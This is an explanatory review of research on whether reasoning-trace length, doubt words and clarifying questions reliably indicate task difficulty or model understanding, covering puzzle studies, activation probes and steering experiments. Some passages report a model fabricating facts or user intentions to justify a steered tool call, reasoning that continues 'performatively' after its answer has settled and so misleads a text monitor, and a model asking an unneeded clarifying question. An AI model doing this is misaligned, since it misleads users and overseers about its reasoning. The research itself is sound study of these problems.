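| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks to another peg, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 | 8 or 9 disks (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers in a row with one gap | (N + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their agents across, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | No single formula | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
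| Blocks World | Restack N blocks in a given order | Roughly proportional to N | 30 blocks |

They tested five reasoning models or settings, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. The models wrote longer traces as the puzzles grew, but near the size at which a model's accuracy collapsed, its traces began to shorten, even though they were mostly well below the limit. The decline was clearest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

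If reasoning length rises and then falls as puzzles get harder, a trace of moderate length could come from a puzzle that the model solves comfortably or from one far beyond its ability. The ask rate has the same weakness.

### Why the traces might get shorter

Shojaee and colleagues read the decline as a basic limit on how models scale their reasoning. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a more favourable interpretation, in which the models implicitly recognise that they cannot finish and reduce their effort. A short trace on a huge puzzle would then suggest that the model has judged its abilities correctly.

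A model might also know how to solve the puzzle but decline to write out the answer. According to *New Apple study challenges whether AI models truly “reason” through problems*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke noticed that DeepSeek-R1 immediately declined to list the moves when a Tower of Hanoi puzzle needed more than 1,000. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, quotes a model that stopped partway through the moves "to avoid making this too long". Trace length alone cannot show whether a model stopped because it didn't know how to continue or because it declined to list the remaining moves, though the wording of the trace sometimes can.

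Lawsen also objected that solutions to the largest puzzles did not fit within the output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit allows a solution for 12 disks but not for 13, which would take about 82,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. However, a solution for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, and the models usually made their first mistake around move 40 or 50 of the 255. The output limit therefore cannot explain the failures at eight disks, as Lawsen concedes in a revised version, though a model might still stop early because it wrongly estimates how many tokens it has left.

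A small, steady error rate could also cause the collapse. Suppose a model makes each move correctly 99% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle. It would solve 73% of puzzles with five disks (31 moves), 28% with seven (127 moves) and 8% with eight (255 moves). On a graph, its accuracy would seem to collapse, even though its error rate per move stayed the same.

Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule this out by rerunning DeepSeek-R1 with random sampling turned off, and its accuracy still collapsed on every puzzle. But this only removes errors that come from choosing tokens at random, and a model can still make mistakes whenever it gives a wrong token the highest probability. River Crossing is better evidence against the explanation, because a model with 99% accuracy per move would solve about 90% of the 11-move puzzles.

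As Lawsen pointed out, the original River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat had no solution, so the models could only fail them. Shojaee and colleagues now report only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. This correction also matters for trace length, since a short trace is the ideal response to an impossible puzzle. But the models were already failing at three pairs, where a solution exists.

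Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would solve a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 32,767 moves. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm figures. The models could therefore state the method, but they may have recalled it, since the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook example. Shojaee and colleagues had found that putting the method in the prompt did not help models list the moves correctly. Both results fit a model that knows the method but makes mistakes when applying it hundreds of times.

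Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, defends the Apple study in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* and dismisses Lawsen's reply as an error-ridden joke written by AI. Lawsen does credit Claude Opus with most of the writing and corrects several mistakes from the first version. But the reply's point about the boat is right regardless of who wrote it.

### Moves as a measure of difficulty

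The dispute also exposed a problem with using the number of moves to measure difficulty. The models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that required about 100 moves, but consistently failed River Crossing puzzles that required about ten. Lawsen argues that this is because a simple rule determines each move in the Tower of Hanoi, so even a long solution requires little search. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) similarly treats the number of possible actions as an obstacle separate from solution length.

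Shojaee and colleagues suggest familiarity as a different explanation. They doubt that search is the main difficulty, because there are fewer ways to play out an 11-move River Crossing than a 255-move Tower of Hanoi. They suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web and that few appeared in the models' training data. They therefore compare sizes within each puzzle, not across puzzles. They cannot check the training data, so their explanation remains a guess.

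Familiarity may change with size even within one puzzle. Textbooks often include the three-disk solution to the Tower of Hanoi, but few people have reason to print the ten-disk solution. A model's traces could therefore change with the number of disks partly because larger puzzles are rarer.

### Later models

Newer models have done better on at least some of these puzzles. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5-mini solved 73% of a set of Tower of Hanoi problems without help, which the paper says contradicts the earlier claims. This figure is an average over different sizes, so it does not show whether accuracy still collapses at some larger size. The comparison also covers only success, not the length of traces.

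*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models still failed abruptly on most of its tasks once complexity passed some level, even with large token budgets. Below that level, they did well. According to the paper, models do not stop reasoning on hard problems but make more invalid steps.

The evidence on output length is mixed. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) sorted mathematics problems into four levels, and correct solutions were rare above level 0. The table shows the average number of output tokens, in thousands.

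| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.3 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 73.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.8 | 63.5 | 61.8 | 54.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.2 | 53.7 | 60.6 | 64.1 |
| GLM 5.1 | 56.1 | 67.9 | 59.5 | 59.4 |
| GPT 5.4 Pro | 34.9 | 51.2 | 40.9 | 26.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8 | 24.3 | 22.1 | 19.9 |

As problems got harder, GPT 5.4 Pro's output clearly rose and then fell. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote less with each increase in difficulty, while Kimi K2.6 wrote the most on the hardest problems. Among failed attempts alone, Claude Opus 4.6's output fell from 101,700 tokens at level 0 to 73,900 at level 3, and output from Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro declined similarly. The models also switched strategy more often per 1,000 tokens on harder problems. The paper's simplest interpretation is that they abandon each approach sooner.

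The difficulty of these problems cannot be computed, so the figures do not directly replicate the Apple experiment. But they show that some recent models still write less on problems further beyond their ability. A user who took a shorter trace from these models to mean an easier problem could be badly wrong about the hardest ones.

### Number of steps and number of states

Results on the puzzles suggest that reasoning length may respond to one kind of difficulty and not another. Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025) tested this in *Critical Thinking* by describing ten tasks as state machines. A state machine is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them according to its input. For example, a solver can work out whether 00110 has an odd or even number of 1s by reading one digit at a time and tracking whether the count so far is odd or even. That problem has two states and takes five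 steps.

The number of steps and the number of states can vary independently in most of the tasks. In one task, people swap objects and the model has to say who ends up with what. More swaps add steps, and more objects add states. Lee and colleagues sampled many answers to problems of each kind and found the trace length at which each model was most often right. They then correlated this length with both numbers.

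| Model | Correlation with steps | Correlation with states |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| o3-mini | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | −0.88 |
| Average of all 11 models | 0.80 | 0.23 |

The best length was correlated with the number of steps in every model. Its correlation with the number of states was much weaker on average, but the average may understate it, because one small distilled model had a correlation of −0.88 and the other ten average 0.34. In one of the ten tasks, the number of people determines both the number of steps and the number of states, so that task cannot separate the two.

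Lee and colleagues measured the length that worked best, which may differ from the length a model usually writes. The two lengths are probably related, because developers reward correct answers in training. But a model could write far more than it needs, as DeepSeek-R1 does on school arithmetic problems that are missing a number.

If models write a line or so for each step, trace length should rise with the number of steps. Long traces would then partly measure the length of a task instead of its difficulty. For example, an agent repairing a PDF export that fails because one setting interacts with many others might write little and still get the repair wrong.

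## Reasoning length compared with a model's internal state

A model may already have its answer while it is still writing a long reasoning trace, though a user watching the trace may assume it is still working the answer out. Researchers who run the model themselves can check this by stopping partway through the trace and testing whether the final answer is already available. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b in *Reasoning Theater*. They call reasoning performative when a model is already strongly confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were not.

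The study used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Redux and GPQA Diamond. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU, an exam that covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to answer.

### Three readings of a partial trace

An activation probe is a small classifier trained to extract information from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes for each token. Boppana and colleagues trained theirs to predict which option the model would finally choose, using the activations from the beginning of a reasoning trace up to a random point. The probe learns how much weight to give each token. On R1's MMLU traces, it was right 88% of the time, averaged over all positions. A simpler probe that used one token at a time was right 32% of the time, barely above chance.

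Forced answering needs no trained classifier. The researchers cut off the trace, insert text that ends the reasoning and begins the answer, and check which answer letter the model assigns the highest probability.

The text monitor is a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which receives only the question and the partial trace. It is instructed to predict the first model's choice without solving the question, and to reply "N/A" if the text does not yet favour an option.

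One MMLU question asks what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted R1's final choice with over 90% confidence before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. On a question about Python code, the probe first predicted an answer that would be right in Python 2. Partway through, R1 identified that the question specified Python 3, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed.

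The first pattern was common on MMLU, where the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start of the trace and the monitor matched their accuracy later. On GPQA Diamond, all three began near chance and improved gradually.

Boppana and colleagues summarise the gap by how much faster or slower the monitor's accuracy rises than that of each of the other two readings. A value near 0 means that the monitor and the other reading improve at about the same rate.

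| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is very sharp for R1. For gpt-oss-120b, the gap on GPQA Diamond is still more than half the size of the gap on MMLU, so even hard questions produced substantial performative reasoning by this measure. The measure also excludes any constant lead, so it would be 0 if the probe stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout.

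The monitor's instructions probably account for some of the gap, because a monitor allowed to solve an easy question could often give the answer immediately. The gap therefore shows that the text does not yet state a choice, but not that a reader would be unable to work out the answer.

### Why length overstates deliberation on easy questions

A model can stop reasoning early if its answer is already available. Boppana and colleagues ended each trace once the probe's confidence passed a threshold, and took the probe's answer. They report using up to 80% fewer tokens on MMLU and 30% fewer on GPQA Diamond, at similar accuracy. The reduction depends on the threshold. With R1, a 95% threshold cut tokens by 68% on MMLU, and an 80% threshold cut them by 50% on GPQA Diamond. Both kept 97% of the original accuracy.

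Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens on an easy question and 4,000 on a hard one, and that 80% of the first trace and 30% of the second come after the answer has settled. The model then wrote 200 tokens before the easy answer settled and 2,800 before the hard one did. The full trace is five times as long as the part before settling on the easy question, but only about 1.4 times as long on the hard one. Total length still ranks the two questions correctly, but it understates the difference in deliberation, which is fourfold by total length and 14-fold by this measure.

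Which questions are easy depends on the model. On MMLU, the probe for the smallest distilled version of R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. The full-sized R1 probably encoded more of the answers at the outset. Two models could write equally long traces on the same question even if only one of them used the trace to find the answer.

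A model may use the text after its answer settles to check that answer, which can be worthwhile even when the answer doesn't change. Stopping early also reduced accuracy slightly, so some questions did need the rest of the trace.

On harder questions, the reasoning trace can contribute a lot, as Carlon and colleagues found when they interrupted Qwen3-14B. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) found the same when they forced answers from five Qwen3 and gpt-oss models. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose from 31–42% with no reasoning to 49–73% with the full trace, while random tokens of the same length barely helped.

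### Backtracking and "aha" moments

A trace often includes moments where the model seems to change its mind. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini label these as backtracking ("Actually, that's wrong"), realisations ("I see now") or reconsiderations ("But wait"). They then separated out the MMLU responses in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These made up 215 of R1's 522 responses and 124 of gpt-oss-120b's 514. The table gives the number of such moments per reasoning step, where a step is a paragraph.

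| Model | Confident throughout | All other responses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.053 | 0.096 |

These moments were about twice as common in the less confident responses, which suggests that they are not just stylistic. But the paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief. R1's overall rate of 0.038 implies that roughly 15% of them came from responses in which the probe was confident throughout. The less confident group also includes responses with no large shift, such as one where confidence rose from 85% to 95%.

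Difficulty could explain some of the difference, because the questions R1 was less confident about were probably harder. Length could also affect how responses were sorted. If confidence had an independent 0.5% chance of falling below 90% at each step, 82% of 40-step traces would count as confident throughout, but only 37% of 200-step traces would. Counting moments per step does not correct for this.

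The timing is even less clear. Boppana and colleagues tested whether reconsiderations in the text tended to occur within ten steps of a shift of at least 20 percentage points in the probe's confidence. For R1, reconsiderations were about twice as common after such a shift as otherwise on MMLU, but not on GPQA Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, the text sometimes seemed to change first. The results also varied substantially with the size of the shift and the number of steps allowed. They concluded that there was no consistent local pattern, so a "wait" in the trace does not reliably mark when the model's answer changes.

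### Does doubt predict errors?

In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) tested whether expressions of doubt help predict errors, as one might expect if the doubt reflects real uncertainty. They used 15,282 responses from 15 open models, some with reasoning training and some without, to questions from six benchmarks, three of which included images. GPT-4o labelled each response for nine behaviours, including expressing doubt, considering alternatives and correcting an earlier step.

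For each behaviour, they calculated

lift = accuracy when the behaviour is present − accuracy when it is absent

The next table shows the three behaviours that were much more common in the reasoning models. The last column comes from a separate test in which the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B answered each of 250 mathematics problems eight times, and the researchers compared attempts at the same problem.

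| Behaviour | Reasoning models | Other models | Lift, text questions | Lift, image questions | Lift, same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing doubt | 25–85% | 4–28% | −13.9 points | −16.1 points | +0.6 points |
| Considering alternatives | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1.0 | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Correcting a step | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12.4 | +20.1 | +26.7 |

Reasoning training increased expressions of doubt three- to sevenfold, yet answers that contained doubt were less likely to be right. Among answers to the same problem, doubt predicted almost nothing about whether an answer was right. The negative association in the pooled results is therefore probably largely due to harder problems producing both more doubt and more wrong answers.

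Longer traces have more room for expressions of doubt, but length does not fully explain the increase. When text responses were grouped by length, the reasoning models expressed more doubt in every group except the shortest.

GPT-4o saw the correct answer when it labelled the responses, which could have influenced its judgements. This is a serious concern for confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning, a behaviour with one of the highest lifts (72 to 80 points). A judge who knows that an answer is wrong can easily decide that the model's confidence was misplaced. Doubt is easier to recognise from the wording alone. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports strong agreement between an automatic doubt classifier and the majority of four human annotators (a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). GPT wrote half the test sentences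 as variations on typical doubtful phrases, so ordinary traces may be harder to label. Even reliable labels would not show what the expressed doubt is evidence of.

The findings of Nyandwi and colleagues are compatible with those of Boppana and colleagues, because training may determine how readily a model writes "wait" in general, while uncertainty on a particular question makes it more or less likely to do so. In the MMLU responses, gpt-oss-120b changed course more often when the probe was confident throughout (0.053 times per step) than R1 did when the probe was not (0.045). Someone who compared the two models by counting these changes could wrongly conclude that gpt-oss-120b was less certain than R1 in these cases, even though its answer had settled early.

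A model can also be genuinely uncertain halfway through its reasoning without going on to make an error, because it may still recover. Among responses with at least one detected reasoning flaw, those in which the model corrected a step were 39 percentage points more likely to end in a correct answer.

A prompt can also make a model express doubt. When Nyandwi and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step, the share of its mathematics responses that contained doubt rose from 55.0% to 97.6%, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2%. The prompt changed other features of the traces too, so the extra doubt may not have caused the drop in accuracy. But when almost every response contains doubt, users can no longer use it to decide which answers to check.

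### Choices that are readable before reasoning starts

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied the same question in agents deciding whether to call a tool, such as a weather service. They trained simple probes on the activations of Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B just before the first reasoning token. Across two benchmarks, the probes predicted the eventual choice with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models, and above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark combinations. These early predictions matched those of a probe at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

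This could partly reflect the prompt. Some prompts in one benchmark include no tools, so a probe could predict some choices by detecting the empty tool list rather than a decision.

To test whether the internal signal affects the choice, Esakkiraja and colleagues altered it directly. They averaged the activations before tool calls and before responses without one, and took the difference:

v = average activation before a tool call − average activation before no tool call

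They then added a multiple of v to the model's activations to push the model towards a tool call, or subtracted it to push the model away. At the strongest setting, this changed between 11% and 79% of choices, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether v was added or subtracted. A push in an unrelated direction, taken from true-or-false questions, changed none.

The table shows average reasoning length in tokens for Qwen3-4B, before and after the push. BFCL and When2Call are the two benchmarks.

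| Push | When the choice changed | When the choice stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| When2Call, towards a tool | 420 → 735 | 158 → 156 |
| When2Call, away from a tool | 537 → 741 | 208 → 477 |
| BFCL, towards a tool | 431 → 598 | 307 → 305 |
| BFCL, away from a tool | 442 → 791 | 266 → 474 |

The traces became longer in six of these eight groups, and in seven of the eight for GLM-Z1-9B. The requests were the same, so the extra length came from the researchers' change to the activations, not from harder requests or the model finding more to consider.

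Before any intervention, the choices that later changed had longer traces on average than those that did not, for both models and all four kinds of push. A longer trace may therefore indicate a less settled choice, although the requests in the two groups also differed.

In one case, the user asked for a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton. Qwen3-4B originally wrote five sentences and called the search tool. When the researchers pushed it away from using a tool, it wrote almost three times as much, including doubts about whether it needed the state as well as the city, and ended by asking the user for more details. The request already contained enough information, but the clarifying question would look careful to a user.

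Qwen3-4B also invented reasons when pushed towards a tool call. Two language models classified the changes in its reasoning, and their classifications agreed in 58 cases where it switched to a tool call on When2Call. In 53 of these, both classified the reasoning as making up facts, settings or user intentions to justify the call.

These experiments show that the internal direction can influence the choice, but not that the choice was final before the reasoning began. Esakkiraja and colleagues applied the push both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote its response, so the push could have affected every step of the reasoning. They also used the unrelated push only to test whether choices changed, so the experiments don't show whether other disturbances would also lengthen traces.

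A model's decision can also form during its reasoning. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) tested whether Qwen3-8B would speak or stay silent at a given point in a group conversation. Before the model reasoned, a probe predicted its choice with an AUROC of 0.664, barely better than the 0.631 from a classifier that saw only the conversation text. After the model reasoned, the probe's AUROC was 0.976. They conclude that the decision mostly formed during the reasoning. In a version of the model trained to decide without reasoning, the AUROC was already 0.997 at the end of the prompt.

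### Internal measures also need a correction for length

It might seem that researchers could avoid the problems of trace length by measuring a model's internal activity instead. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, show that internal measures can have the same confound. They treat a model's activations as a point that moves as the model writes, and measure how direct its path is:

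directness = distance from start to end / total distance travelled

A straight path has a directness of 1. A wandering path becomes less direct as it gets longer, even if the way it moves never changes. In a random walk, the distance from the start grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so directness is about 0.10 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400. Hard problems lead to longer traces, so they would seem to produce less direct paths whatever the model was doing.

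Gjølbye and colleagues compared six reasoning models with similar models without reasoning training, on 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and logic. They estimated difficulty from the success rates of 32 models. On the programming problems, the reasoning models' directness had a median correlation of −0.73 with difficulty. They then predicted directness from the logarithm of trace length and correlated the residuals with difficulty, which changed the median to +0.41. The table shows the corrected medians.

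| Problems | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Logic | +0.26 | +0.24 |

After the correction, reasoning models' paths on hard programming problems look more direct than their length would predict, whereas the uncorrected results might have led a researcher to conclude that the models lose track of the problem. Reasoning models differ clearly from the others only in programming, so the difference is not a general feature of reasoning training.

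Length and difficulty rise together, so if the correction uses a slightly wrong curve for length, some of the error can look like an effect of difficulty. Gjølbye and colleagues tried four kinds of correction. In programming, the gap between reasoning models and the others appeared with all four, but its size varied.

### What a probe cannot show

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Gjølbye and colleagues trained simple probes that predicted how difficult a problem was, but when they pushed the activations along the direction for difficulty, the paths did not change in proportion to the push. Steering provides better evidence of use, as in the tool-call experiments, although a strong artificial push may have effects that ordinary activations do not.

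A probe may also partly work out the answer itself, instead of only reading it from the model's internal state. Boppana and colleagues trained a probe on randomly assigned answers, and it did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that their real probe only reads out existing information. That test is weak, because nothing could predict random answers to new questions. The forced answers are more convincing evidence because the model produces them itself.

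Formatting can distort forced answers. Ballon and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's tendency to put answers in a special box format biased its forced answers towards option A, which lowered its measured accuracy at the end of the trace. Mendi and Bent found that cutting a trace short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more. Some of the apparent effect of removing the reasoning therefore came from disrupting its usual format.

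The timing of a probe's reading also matters. Near the end of a trace, the activations contain information about everything the model has written, so a probe that predicts the answer there may only be detecting a conclusion already in the text.

Boppana and colleagues' probe predicts what the model will answer, not whether it understands the question. A model that settles early on a wrong option because of a misleading association can look as certain as one that understands the subject. Ballon and colleagues found that models became more confident in their wrong answers as well as their right ones as reasoning went on.

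A probe might show that the agent asked to repair "export" had settled on the spreadsheet export before it wrote anything. The developer would then know that the agent was not choosing between the two exports in the pages of reasoning that followed, but she would still have to tell it that she meant the PDF.

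## How to test whether a proxy is valid

Researchers can compare a behaviour with the results of an activation probe or with graded answers. Neither measures understanding directly, and there is no agreed measure that does, so researchers have to choose a standard that fits the claim they are testing.

The easiest standard to apply is whether the model's answer is right. Nwadike and colleagues illustrate its weakness with school maths questions. A model that has seen only three of them may have to work out the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may answer the next by following a familiar pattern. A grader would give both correct answers the same mark. Testing many variants of each question makes memorised answers less useful, but a model can still follow a familiar pattern.

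### Using a concept in more than one way

A stricter standard requires a model to both define a concept and use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that short exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one request for a definition exposes the mistake.

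They call a set of questions a keystone if a person can answer all of them correctly only by having the concept right. Let f be an interpretation of the concept, which labels every possible example or definition as valid or invalid, and let f* be the correct interpretation. For a keystone set S,

if a person could hold f, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

The same exam works for language models if they misunderstand concepts only in ways that people do. A model that answers the keystone questions correctly but still misinterprets the concept has what Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin understanding.

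"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they did, they still failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one. They also gave the wrong answer to just over a quarter of yes-or-no questions about examples, where guessing would get half wrong. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then correctly judged that its own words did not rhyme.

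In another test, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and was later asked to classify it. GPT-4o's classification conflicted with its original answer about 32% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 2%. But DeepSeek-R1 failed 39% of the tasks that required it to produce an example and 52% of the editing tasks, so a model can be consistent and still misuse a concept.

The main weakness is that Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how often people define a concept correctly and then misapply it. They give examples of failures that they think nobody who knew the concept would make. However, a student can define a Nash equilibrium (a situation in which no player gains by changing strategy alone) and still make a mistake when constructing one. The models tested also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the failure rates may not apply to current ones.

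The keystone argument also applies to behavioural proxies. A precise clarifying question may not show that a language model knows a project, even if it reliably shows that a person does.

### What happens inside the model

Using a concept consistently is still only behaviour. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to some length. It could pass any test within that length by looking up the replies. Block argued that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour, so two systems could behave identically even though only one was intelligent.

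No real model could store the whole table. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^60 sequences of 20 words, though most would be nonsense. But a model could memorise the part of the table that a particular test covers. New questions help to rule this out, and evidence about the model's internal workings can also help.

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding that such evidence might support. In conceptual understanding, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing through one internal representation. In state-of-the-world understanding, it connects these representations into facts and can update them as things change. In principled understanding, it replaces memorised cases with a compact rule that accounts for them.

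Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, has been cited as an example of a model tracking a changing world. Its training data left out a quarter of the game tree, but it still predicted legal moves in games from that part. Probes could read the state of all 64 squares from its activations. When researchers altered the internal representation of a disc, the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one, which memorised games would not explain.

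Even this model seemed to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler shortcuts were then good enough. A model may therefore understand a task in this sense at one moment and use a shortcut at the next. Beckmann and Queloz also warn that a closed game with 64 squares is much easier to track than the wider world.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* describes three checks on an internal representation, using one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. The representation responded to many descriptions of the bridge, including images and text in different languages. Its strongest responses were specific to that bridge. Amplifying it also changed the output, so much that the model claimed to be the bridge. Similar checks could be applied to a claimed representation of "missing information". It should respond to different kinds of omission, respond less to sentences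 that are odd but omit nothing, and change how often the model asks for clarification when amplified.

### Matching the standard to the claim

Some claims about a proxy don't require evidence about the model's internals. The table lists some claims about the agent that repaired the export and a suitable standard of evidence for each.

| Claim | Suitable standard |
|---|---|
| Its longer traces are more likely to end in a faulty repair | Graded repairs |
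| It asks when a request leaves something out | Requests with known deletions, and the content of its questions |
| It has a good grasp of PDF software | Correct and consistent work on varied, unfamiliar tasks |
| It had not chosen an export before it asked | Internal evidence, supported by intervention |

A manager who uses trace length to decide which repairs to check needs only the first claim. The prediction would be just as useful if the agent worked like Block's machine. The problem starts when the manager also concludes that long traces show what the agent does or doesn't understand.

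### A validation study with programmers

Software researchers face a similar problem when they study how hard code is to understand. They often have students answer questions about short pieces of code, then use the students' times or scores as proxies. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 such proxies with the judgements of professional software engineers.

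Five experienced engineers ranked eight Java methods from easiest to hardest to understand. The methods came from real projects, and each was 18 to 22 lines long and readable without knowledge of the rest of the project. In the first round, the engineers worked alone. In the second, they saw each other's anonymised reasons, and in the third, they discussed their disagreements in an anonymous forum. They could revise their rankings in both later rounds. This is a version of the Delphi method, which aims to reach expert agreement without letting seniority or personality dominate.

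Eight snippets make 28 pairs. In the first round, at least two engineers put the snippets in opposite orders for 13 of these pairs. By the third round, this was true of only four pairs. Arvan and colleagues averaged the final rankings to get a standard for testing the proxies.

Separately, 44 computer science students read the same snippets and answered questions. For some questions, they had to work out the output for a given input, such as what a method for checking project names returns for "al_". Others were about syntax, such as whether a particular variable appears in a conditional expression. The students also described what the code did and rated its difficulty.

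The table shows how well some of the proxies matched the engineers' ranking. The measure is Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair.

| What students did | Proxy | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the output | Time | 0.86 |
| Predicted the output correctly | Time | 0.79 |
| Described what the code did | Time | 0.71 |
| Rated the difficulty of the task | Rating | 0.64 |
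| Rated the difficulty of the snippet | Rating | 0.50 |
| Read the snippet | Time | 0.50 |
| Answered the syntax question | Time | −0.21 |
| Answered the syntax question | Correctness | −0.37 |

Correctness on the output questions was also among the stronger proxies. The difference between output and syntax questions makes sense, because a student must follow what the code does to predict its output but can often find a variable just by scanning for it.

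Eight snippets are too few to rank the proxies precisely. Without ties, a τ of 0.86 means that the two rankings agree on 26 of the 28 pairs of snippets, and a τ of 0.71 means that they agree on 24, so the best and third-best proxies differ by only two pairs. The result for output time (p = 0.002) would remain significant after a strict correction for testing 14 proxies. The negative correlations for syntax are not significantly different from zero, so they neither support using syntax questions nor show that harder code makes those questions easier.

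The study also validates proxies only for the difficulty of code, not for whether a particular student understood it. Arvan and colleagues averaged each proxy across students, and the correlations were lower and more variable when they used data from individual students instead. A student who took a long time over an output question may have understood the code eventually or not at all.

Taking longer was a good proxy on one task and a poor one on another. The same could be true of reasoning length, so researchers need to validate it for each kind of task. They could use a similar design with coding agents. Experienced developers could rank requests by how much information is missing, without seeing what any agent did, and researchers could then compare that ranking with each agent's ask rate.

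### A procedure for AI models

The following steps combine that approach with the controls used in experiments on models.

1. Name the target. "Does the agent know which export the user means?" has a definite answer, while "does the agent understand?" could refer to its grasp of the request, its grasp of the subject or its uncertainty.
2. Measure difficulty separately, without using the behaviour under study.
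3. Compare several attempts at the same task, so that each task serves as its own baseline, as in a regression with item fixed effects.
4. Change understanding while keeping difficulty fixed, then change difficulty while keeping understanding fixed. A negative control, such as an unreadable task, is an extreme version of the first change.
5. Test whether the proxy improves predictions based on difficulty alone.
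6. Repeat the test on new tasks, models and settings.
7. Repeat it again if developers train a model on the proxy.

Comparing attempts can't reveal a gap in knowledge that every attempt shares, so researchers also have to change what the agent knows.

Suppose researchers write repair requests for easy and hard bugs, then delete the word "PDF" from half the requests of each kind. The table gives invented figures for how often two agents ask a question.

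| Agent | Complete request, easy bug | Complete request, hard bug | Detail missing, easy bug | Detail missing, hard bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 7% | 60% | 62% |
| B | 10% | 40% | 13% | 43% |

The rate at which Agent A asks questions rises by 55 percentage points when the detail is missing and by 2 when the bug is hard. Agent B's rate rises by 3 points for the missing detail and 30 for the hard bug. Agent A's questions are therefore a much better sign than Agent B's that something is missing from the request.

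Everyday logs could hide this difference. If 80% of vague requests and 20% of complete ones involved hard bugs, agent B would ask questions on 37% of the vague requests and 16% of the complete ones. It would seem good at noticing missing information, but most of the gap would arise because hard bugs were more common among the vague requests.

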